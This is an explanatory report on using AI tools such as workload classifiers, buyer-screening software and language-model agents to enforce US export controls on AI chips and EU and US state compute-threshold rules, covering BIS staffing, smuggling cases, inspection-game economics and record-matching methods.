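# AI-Based Monitoring for Enforcing Rules on AI Chips and Large Training Runs

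## What chip and compute rules cover, and what counts as detection

AI-based monitoring of chips and training runs uses machine learning to notice when someone breaks the laws on advanced AI hardware and very large AI models. Export controls, mostly American, limit who may buy or use AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. Newer laws in the European Union and a few US states impose duties once the computing used to make a model passes a fixed total. Enforcing either kind of law depends on knowing where a chip is, who uses it, and what it has computed, all of which a violator has good reason to hide.

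### Why governments can regulate computing

To train a model, a developer runs a program that works through a huge amount of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the laws on large models set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

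An H100 can do about 10^15 of these operations a second, but a large training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. A developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in three months, with fast links between them and an electricity supply of 40 megawatts or more.

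Regulators focus mainly on computing because chips are easier to track than code or data, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, only a handful of companies make the advanced ones, and a building with tens of thousands of them is hard to overlook. A weakness of this approach is that the same chips do both training and inference, so knowing that a company has them reveals little about how it uses them.

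An enforcer therefore has to look for two violations. The first is diversion, in which someone moves a chip to a buyer, country or use that its export terms do not allow. The evidence is found in sales records, shipping papers, company registers and the chip's physical location. The second is hidden computation, a training run that its developer should have declared or that the law barred. The evidence for this is in power draw, network traffic, the chips' own counters and the cloud bill. Either violation can happen without the other. A smuggled chip may be used only for harmless work, and a developer may exceed a legal threshold using legally bought chips.

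### US export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces export controls. It restricted China's access to advanced computing chips in October 2022 and strengthened the restrictions a year later (BIS, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*). In January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced and has since withdrawn.

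Throughout, the controls applied to the hardware, so a Chinese company that could not get a licence to buy chips could still rent them in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through a cloud fell outside the export regulations. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

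On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented on it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else writes AI, because an executive order requires it. BIS has to enforce the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

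The rule's central control covers data centres anywhere in the world. A party needs a licence to export, re-export or hand over advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, so a seller gains little by not checking. The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from the listed countries.

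Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which puts the new threshold at about 760 chips of that generation. On the assumptions used above, 760 H100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten years to reach 10^26, so the US threshold is far below the size of a frontier training cluster. TPP also differs from a FLOP total, which measures how much a developer has computed rather than how fast a customer could compute.

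Two features in Morrison Foerster's account make the control hard to police at the point of sale. The threshold applies across "linked data centres", sites that share work over a network as a unified whole, so an inspector who counts chips in one building may miss the violation. And the control persists after export. An operator who bought chips for permitted clients, and later rents them to a Chinese-owned one above the threshold, needs a licence at that moment, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. (The rule also makes assertions about the legality of those older arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.)

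The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. This short exemption matters for monitoring because enforcement may depend on what the chips are computing, as well as on who the customer is and where they are, as would be normal for an export rule. For example, someone may have to establish whether a Chinese-owned customer is using rented chips to rank videos or to train a language model.

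The other main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible penalties include import restrictions.

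### Thresholds on training

A compute threshold is a total number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The European Union has the lower of the two thresholds. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and classifies such a model as one with systemic risk. Reaching that total takes about 3,200 H100s running for three months, and an older Commission estimate puts the training cost in the tens of millions of euros. The threshold is a fairly crude proxy for what a model can do. The Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also classify a model below it as having systemic risk based on the model's capabilities.

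Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must itself notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the total, or of learning that it will. It must then also assess and reduce risks and report incidents. If the Commission "becomes aware" of a model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model anyway. A scientific panel can send it an alert, but the two articles contain no procedure for measuring anyone's computing. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

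California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the count includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model can therefore exceed the threshold months after its main training ended, through a job that looks small by itself. The law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and places heavier duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold from 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's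 AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal threshold too, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also started work on know-your-customer rules that would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

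Each rule in force leaves somebody with a fact to notice:

| Rule | What someone has to notice | Who can notice it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| US licences by buyer and destination | A chip has reached a company or country that needed a licence | Sellers, shippers, customs officers |
| US control on remote access | A data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to a company with a listed headquarters or parent, for work other than a recommender system | The data centre's operator |
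| EU AI Act | A model's training total has passed 10^25 FLOP, or will | The developer |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A model's total has passed 10^26 operations | The developer |

The right-hand column shows that the people best placed to see a violation are mostly the ones who would commit it or profit from it.

### Who is evading

How far an enforcer can trust a measurement depends on what the evader controls. A cloud customer controls only its own software. It can lie about its name or parent company and try to make one kind of job look like another. But the cloud provider owns the machines, electricity meters, network switches and billing system, and the customer cannot tamper with them.

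*Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, builds on this advantage. It proposes that providers should secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers do and act on violations. It claims that non-confidential information, most of which providers already have, is enough to determine a job's type (large-scale training or inference, for instance) and how much computing it has used. If that holds up against customers who try to disguise their work, a regulator could check a declared compute total without reading anyone's code or data.

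None of this helps if the provider is cheating. An operator, meaning whoever owns or runs the monitored hardware, controls the whole machine, so it can alter the software that chips use to report on themselves, interfere with the meters, or move the chips. Readings from an operator's own equipment are about as trustworthy as the operator's word, unless the operator can't access the instrument or the instrument would reveal tampering.

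The November 2026 rule has to cover deception by customers and by data centres. A Chinese-owned customer that hides its parent behind a shell company deceives the data centre, whose records may expose the deception. A data centre that knowingly serves such a customer without a licence deceives BIS. If the customer and data centre work together, the enforcer should assume the worse case and treat them as a single operator.

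### Detection rates and base rates

A detector's detection rate is the share of violations it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases it flags. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are violations.

In a hypothetical example, an inspector screens 10,000 cloud jobs, 10 of which break a rule, using a detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The detector flags 9 of the 10 violations and about 100 of the 9,990 lawful jobs. The inspector must then investigate about 109 alarms, of which only one in twelve is real. If 1,000 of the jobs had broken the rule, the same detector would have produced 900 real alarms and 90 false ones.

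A developer of such a tool can measure the two error rates in a laboratory, at least for the methods of hiding that it thought to include. But nobody has a reliable count of hidden training runs, so the base rate is unknown. Without at least a rough estimate of it, an enforcer who buys a "99 per cent accurate" detector cannot tell what share of the alarms will be real.

### What AI-based monitoring includes

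A workload classifier, one of the simpler tools, is a statistical model that infers from measurements what kind of job a chip is running. Its builder records telemetry (the readings that hardware reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use) from many jobs of known type, and fits the model to tell them apart. Given readings from an unknown job, the model returns a probability that the job is training. Such a model can be small and need little compute. Similar tools search trade records for unusual shipments, or satellite images for the cooling equipment of an undeclared data centre.

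Language-model agents are at the other end of the range. In these programs, a language model reads documents, decides what to look up next and records what it finds. An agent could take the name of a data centre's new customer, trace its shareholders through company registers in several countries, compare the address on its order with the one on its shipping papers, and give an investigator a file with the relevant pages attached. Much of the ownership checking that BIS now demands is this kind of work, and most of it is tedious.

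Plain electricity meters and hardware-enabled mechanisms (security features built into chips that report, prove or limit how the chips are used) produce evidence, but they are not AI. AI tools help people interpret that evidence, though a classifier cannot recover a reading that nobody took.

Classifiers and agents also need different kinds of checking. An engineer can run a classifier on thousands of labelled jobs and count its mistakes. An agent produces something closer to an argument, which a person has to verify document by document, and some of those documents will come from the company under suspicion.

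## Why enforcement falls behind evasion

Every file that an AI agent compiles needs a person to check it, and for US export controls most of those people work at BIS. The bureau has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff, which leaves about 430, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. They oversee exports of everything from firearms and fracking equipment to supercomputers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a mismatch between the bureau's staff and its workload before the 2024 election, when it still had nearly 600 employees. In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, Allen said the bureau supervised trillions of dollars of economic activity, with semiconductors as one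 technology category among hundreds.

### A small bureau with a growing workload

BIS's licensing workload had outgrown its staff before anyone left. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that BIS processed 53 per cent more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013. The unit that handles them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so the load rose from about 114 applications a year per position to about 174. BIS gained 182 positions overall, but 104 went to a new office that looks for foreign threats in the technology Americans buy, work that has little to do with exports.

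GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Officials blamed "volatility in the fiscal environment", with some justification. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for the bureau, about a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

Congress has since put more money into enforcement. The table's budget totals come from CSIS and from Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and its 2024 staffing figure comes from GAO. The earlier count of officers abroad comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The remaining figures come from BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to a House committee in July 2026 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

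| | 2024 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | just under $200 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

Congress often grants less than the administration requests. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and got $235 million. Kessler told the committee that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, even one order of magnitude would mean about 3,000 positions, so even the 2027 request is far too small by Kessler's standard.

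Most of the new money pays for enforcement rather than for the unit that writes rules and assesses licences. Transport Topics reports that nearly a fifth of that unit's staff have left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and ten of its twelve most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025. Agents depend on this unit because they can't bring a case until an engineer establishes that the goods needed a licence. Kessler asked for 38 more positions for such work. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, also noted that new regulations had slowed and that exporters were waiting much longer for sensitive licences.

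In the administration's defence, someone familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The same person attributed part of the fall in licences to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent drop in applications. That may well explain the backlog, but the remaining staff still have no more time to follow up leads.

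### What the bureau can see

BIS keeps its information about buyers in several poorly connected systems. Its staff process licence applications in an unclassified system, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review them in a classified one. BIS's background reports on foreign buyers are in a classified document store that only a few people at the other departments can open, and further material is sent by classified email. Energy Department officials told GAO that they do not always know that a background report exists, and so may not think to search for it. Some reviewers got around this by recommending that a licence be refused, because a refusal starts a dispute procedure in which everyone receives the documents.

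BIS agreed that no single system held everything its reviewers needed, and its 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin modernising. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Congress that the bureau's technical infrastructure was still overdue for renewal. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) also describes a shortage of secure rooms and classified workstations. Several proposals would give BIS AI tools for searching trade data, but these tools would have to work across the divide between classified and unclassified records that already slows staff down.

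Even with better software, BIS would still have to track chips mostly through paperwork. It learns about a sale when an exporter applies for a licence or files an export declaration, and both documents give the exporter's own account of the deal. If the first foreign buyer resells the chip to a buyer in another country, US rules may require another licence, but a smuggler will not apply for one. From then on BIS relies on tips, intelligence from other agencies and end-use checks, in which officials verify that a foreign buyer is genuine or that the goods are where they should be. A check after delivery confirms a server's location only on the day of the check. BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks in 2023 across all controlled products and countries, or about one for every 25 licence applications it processed.

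Governments in the countries that chips pass through are better placed than the US to inspect shipments physically. Their customs officers can open a crate or enter a warehouse on their own authority, whereas a visiting US official generally needs the host's cooperation. BIS can benefit from this only if someone maintains relationships with those governments, but several people told Bloomberg that the BIS office created to work with allies on export controls was completely vacant.

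The European Commission's AI Office has more leverage than BIS over the companies it knows about. It deals with a small number of developers that want to sell in Europe and can be fined there, and they are easier to police than anonymous resellers. But it relies on those developers to notify it, and a company that never offers its model in the EU has no duty to do so. The AI Office is therefore no better than BIS at detecting undeclared training runs.

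### How long it takes to react

The size of the known smuggling cases suggests that enforcement can come late, after several shipments have already gone out. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The indictment alleges the smuggling of more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). If a server with eight advanced chips costs around $300,000, that sum buys about 8,000 chips, which is ten times the number that BIS treats as significant under its remote-access rule and too many to move in one consignment.

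In an even larger case, from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting servers through Southeast Asia. The Office of Senator Cotton and Kessler both put the value of the alleged scheme in the billions of dollars, several times the annual budget of the bureau meant to prevent it.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The announcement came 14 months after the scheme began. Investigators knew earlier, since they often stay quiet while they look for buyers and accomplices, so 14 months is an upper limit on how long they took to notice. That limit is still longer than the three months a large cluster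 needs for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Regulators can be slow even to clarify their own rules. Since November 2023, the export regulations have required a licence for advanced chips if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another listed country, wherever the buyer is. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and issued no replacement. Compliance staff at distributors then had to work out whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes Chinese companies with subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan that obtained advanced chips in this period, sometimes reasoning that US controls did not apply to them.

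On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Two days later, BIS published guidance that such sales need a licence. BIS maintains that they always did and that it had enforced the requirement continuously. Some officials privately disagreed, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Tech Times. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, treats the guidance as an admission that BIS had not enforced the controls, since it also allowed companies to keep using chips they had already bought. Alper (2026), reporting for Reuters, was more careful and described a "potential loophole". Tech Times and two Democratic senators say the doubt about the requirement lasted roughly 18 months, but the dates support a shorter period. It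 lasted about a year if it began with the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and under 17 months if it began with the rule itself.

| What happened | Began | Public response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network exported H100 and H200 chips illegally | October 2024 | Justice Department announcement, December 2025 | 14 months |
| Sellers could doubt whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad needed licences | May 2025 | BIS guidance, 31 May 2026 | 12 months |
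| Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy | October 2022 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 49 months |

Embarrassment seems to have prompted both regulatory responses. The May guidance followed a leaked memo. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which concerns the company's sales to the Singapore firm Megaspeed. BIS may have started drafting the rule before the scandal. Still, neither response appears to have followed a measured rise in evasion.

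### How many chips get through

Nobody has measured how many AI chips are smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, gives the most careful public estimate, which is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because any such estimate depends heavily on assumptions about unreported smuggling.

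The width of this range matters because the low and median estimates imply very different training capacity. If a single developer held all the chips, could link them together, and had only H100s, the low estimate of 10,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while the median of 140,000 would need three weeks. The median would therefore be enough hardware for several frontier training runs a year, whereas the low estimate would amount to a nuisance.

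Journalists have instead added up the smuggling they could document. According to CSIS, The Information found at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled after the latest tightening of US controls, a figure that a letter from the Senate Banking Committee later cited. These totals are minimums, and they grow when reporters investigate more, so a rise from one year to the next need not mean that smuggling has grown.

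Kessler has said that BIS catches significant smuggling but is "concerned it's just the tip of the iceberg". McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* still listed the number of diverted chips among the open questions after Huang testified to the Senate in December 2026. Without that number, an enforcer cannot tell whether more arrests reflect better methods or more smuggling.

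### The evader moves second

More staff and better records would shorten these delays but would not remove their main cause. A government has to publish its rules, including the thresholds, the definitions and the list of countries to which exports need a licence. Evaders can read these rules and change course in a week. The regulator then has to notice the change, agree on what it means and draft a response, which evaders will also read.

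A detector that learns from past cases has the same handicap. It needs confirmed violations to learn from, and for AI chips the public record holds perhaps a few dozen. If a tool flags all ten confirmed cases in a test, that is weak evidence of its reliability, because a tool that detects only 74 per cent of violations would do the same about one time in twenty. Confirmed cases are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones existing methods could catch. A tool trained on them learns what careless or unlucky smugglers did, and in researchers' tests, workload classifiers performed worse on hiding methods that were absent from their training data.

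Disputed rules spoil the data in another way. To train a classifier on sales records from May 2025 to May 2026, somebody has to label each sale to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia as lawful or unlawful. BIS says the unlicensed sales were violations, but some others in government say they may not have been.

Game theorists have a simple model for contests like this, the inspection game. Take a developer who could gain an amount g from a hidden training run but would pay a penalty p if caught. The regulator inspects a share q of all developers, and an inspection exposes a hidden run with probability d. The chance of being caught is then q × d, and hiding pays on average

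(1 − qd) × g − qd × p.

A developer can expect to lose money by hiding a training run when qd is greater than g / (g + p), where q is the share of developers inspected, d is the chance that an inspection exposes a hidden run, g is the gain from hiding and p is the penalty if caught. If the gain is $100 million and the penalty is $300 million, the chance of being caught must exceed one in four. If inspections expose half of hidden runs, the regulator has to inspect more than half of all developers. If a new way of hiding cuts that success rate to one in five, the required share rises to 125 per cent, so hiding would be profitable even if the regulator inspected every developer, unless the penalty rose to $400 million.

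Inspections cost money, so the regulator also chooses whether to inspect. If an inspection costs c, detects a violation with probability d, and prevents harm worth L when it does, it is worthwhile only while the share of violators exceeds c / (d × L). Below that level, a regulator short of funds will turn to other work, and evasion becomes attractive again. In the model, cheating therefore settles at a steady level above zero. Cheaper or more reliable inspections lower that level, which is the main argument for AI tools in this field.

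Higher penalties can partly make up for weak detection, and BIS has been raising them. Kessler reported penalties totaling $324 million for 2025, up from $16 million for 2024. A $252 million settlement, like the one BIS reached with the equipment maker Applied Materials, will worry any company with assets and a reputation. A shell company with a rented office has neither, and its owners can close it and open another. To deter those owners, BIS has to rely on a better chance of detection, or on prison sentences for people it can reach.

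A compute threshold also gives developers the option of compute structuring, which means splitting or altering jobs so that none appears to reach the reporting threshold. Structuring makes the work slower or less efficient, but a regulator who examines only jobs that appear to exceed the threshold cannot catch it, so larger fines do not deter it. A developer will do it whenever the gain outweighs the loss of speed or efficiency. Tougher enforcement above the threshold makes structuring more attractive by comparison. Monitoring by FLOP threshold alone therefore works best on developers who were willing to report anyway. To deter the rest, a regulator needs some chance of detecting activity below the threshold, for example by adding up each customer's compute use over a year.

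Fixed thresholds also weaken over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that better algorithms would soon make any fixed number outdated. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A developer could then train a model with that capability in about a year on a cluster no larger than the US remote-access threshold, and the training run would be well below the threshold in California and New York.

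*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models how each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, and their number rises further above what a government will tolerate. An enforcer with the same staff faces more potential violators every year, each of whom needs less hardware.

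Legislators can lower the threshold to keep pace, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than its predecessors. But this would greatly increase the number of organizations to monitor. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover many companies and universities that follow the rules, and because violations would be rarer among the organizations monitored, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

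### Whether detection is the real problem

Many critics of BIS think the government already knows enough and has chosen not to act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made this case in a July 2026 letter. BIS had added no one to its Entity List, the main US export blacklist, since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. Reuters had reported that BIS held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. As part of a trade truce with China, BIS had also suspended for a year a rule that extended the restrictions to companies partly owned by listed firms. China had cited that rule when it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets.

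The most awkward example is in an earlier letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee (2025). In December 2025, hours after the Justice Department announced its case against a network that had been smuggling Nvidia's H200 chips, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the same model to China.

Warren is an opponent of the administration, and much of the July letter repeats press reports. The administration's defenders argue that confidential, case-by-case licence conditions are stricter than the scheme they replaced, and penalties have in fact risen. But the critics are right about how the tools work. Screening software checks buyers against a list, so if officials leave a hundred suspect companies off the list, the software will pass all of them. A licensing decision can also legalise sales that used to count as smuggling, whatever any detector reports.

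The Lawfare article draws the opposite conclusion, that looser rules take more monitoring than a complete ban, because once some chips may go to some Chinese buyers, somebody has to make sure the chips stay with those buyers. It also argues that the United States mainly needs to enforce its existing rules consistently. Both positions can be true. Politics decides which violations a government will pursue, and the quality of detection limits how many of those it can find. A change in political will won't narrow the estimate of smuggling, which ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

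The Megaspeed affair may show whether detection or follow-up failed first in at least one large case. After Huang conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported his defence that Nvidia did not know where its chips were going. At the Senate hearing the next day, Warren wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. A Republican senator has asked for the department's letters to Nvidia. If they contain a specific warning about Megaspeed that neither Nvidia nor the department followed up, better detection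 would have made little difference in that case.

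## Tracing chips from sale to data centre

To identify suspicious buyers like Megaspeed sooner, an enforcer has to establish who is buying, track the chips, and confirm that they stayed at the destination listed in the paperwork. Records cover much of the first two tasks, and AI tools help because BIS has far too few people to read them all. Records are a poor guide to where a chip is today, so confirming that requires a site visit or a location check using the chip itself.

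### Screening the buyer

The simplest check compares the buyer's name with a blacklist. The US Treasury's public search page for its sanctions lists uses two old techniques. Jaro-Winkler scores how many letters two names share and in what order, and Soundex groups names that sound alike in English. Both catch misspellings but work poorly on names from other scripts. The same Chinese surname is spelled Zhang in mainland China, Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong, and a company's English trading name may be unrelated to its Chinese one. Newer tools use multilingual language models to turn each name into a list of numbers, so that different versions of the same name have similar numbers.

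A matching name is weak evidence, so the software also compares addresses, telephone numbers and directors. In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard way to combine such clues. Their method requires two estimates for each field: m, the probability that two records agree if they describe the same company, and u, the probability that they agree if they describe different companies. Each agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u.

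Suppose an analyst is checking whether a new buyer is the same company as one on a blacklist. The registers hold about 50 million firms, so the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 50 million that the two match. Both records list the same telephone number. If records of the same company share a number 90 per cent of the time, and unrelated companies do so one time in a million, the odds rise by a factor of 900,000, to about 1 to 55. The records also list the same director, which the analyst estimates would happen by chance one time in 10,000, and this raises the odds to about 160 to 1 in favour of a match. A shared surname like Wang, which about 7 per cent of people in China have, would have raised the odds only thirteenfold.

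The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, but often they aren't. Company-formation agents register thousands of firms at one address with the same stand-in directors, so two of an agent's clients can share an address and directors but have nothing else in common. Somebody has to keep a list of such addresses and give matches on them less weight.

The software stores its findings as a graph, in which each company, person and address is a point and each recorded relationship is a line. An investigator can search for a path from the buyer to a company barred from buying. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 proposal for modernising BIS, gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that shares a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. Someone who looked up only the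 tractor company would probably find nothing wrong.

Software that checks a buyer's ownership has to follow control up the chain of companies, because the November 2026 rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese parent holds 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which holds 60 per cent of a Malaysian buyer, the parent controls the buyer through two majorities, even though its financial share is only 36 per cent. A tool that multiplies the percentages and flags only results above half would miss this buyer.

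*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes automated checks of this kind as an effective way to uncover concealed owners. The largest alleged case shows how much a name check can miss. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Former officials also told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while the US government may take years to uncover one.

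### Following the shipment

After the sale, the evidence consists of export declarations, shipping papers and the import records that some countries publish or sell. Screening software searches these records for suspicious shipments, such as $40 million of servers ordered by a company that registered three months ago, or more servers than the buyer's building could power. A thousand servers, each with eight advanced chips, draw roughly 10 megawatts in total. If the buyer's site has a 2-megawatt grid connection, an investigator should ask where the other servers went.

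Software can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. If Singapore records many more servers leaving for Malaysia than Malaysia records arriving, some of them may have gone elsewhere. Legitimate trade also produces such gaps, because countries value and classify goods differently, so a sudden change in the gap is a stronger warning sign than its size.

Some tools learn what ordinary consignments look like and give a high score to whatever differs. They need no confirmed violations, but they also flag honest buyers who do something new. Where customs officers have opened and judged many consignments, a model can learn from the results and do much better. Kim and colleagues (2020) developed such a model, *DATE*, with the World Customs Organization to find importers who understate the value of their goods. In their test, 2.24 per cent of all declarations were fraudulent, but among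 the 1 per cent that the model ranked highest, 92.7 per cent were. At those rates, officers who opened the top 100 of 10,000 declarations would find about 93 of the 224 frauds, compared with about two if they chose 100 at random.

BIS can't expect similar results for AI chips, because there are few confirmed cases of chip diversion to learn from. *DATE* had five years of import data, and understating an invoice is a common and repetitive fraud. A chip-screening tool has to rely on anomaly scores and experienced agents' rules of thumb. Its error rate will stay largely unknown until inspectors check a random sample of the shipments it passed.

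A high score is only a reason to investigate further. Analysts used to do this with a search engine, but a language model can now do much of the reading. It extracts each shareholder, date and percentage from the buyer's filings in Malay or Chinese and adds them to the graph. It then searches court records and public tenders for the same names and drafts a case. The analyst still has to check the sources, because a model can misread a table or merge two people with the same name, and one wrong link near the start of an ownership chain makes the rest of the chain unreliable.

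Some of the evidence is public but takes time to read. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 24 contracts for AI systems that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies had awarded through public procurement. CSIS reports that nearly all the chips they could identify were American designs. A language model could search every new procurement notice each night at little cost, but a notice names the final user and seldom the intermediary who broke the law.

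### What followed the 2022 proposal

When CSIS studied BIS in 2022, BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and the large government databases they used crashed routinely. CSIS forecast that "relatively modest investments" in modern data tools could make the analysts 5 to 10 times more productive, but BIS had no such system on which to test this. CSIS estimated the cost at about $25 million a year for five years, based on comparable projects at other agencies.

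The bureau seems to have received little of that money. The modernisation money in its 2025 budget request was about a seventh of what CSIS wanted each year. The "5 to 10 times" figure for AI screening is therefore still a forecast that nobody has fairly tested.

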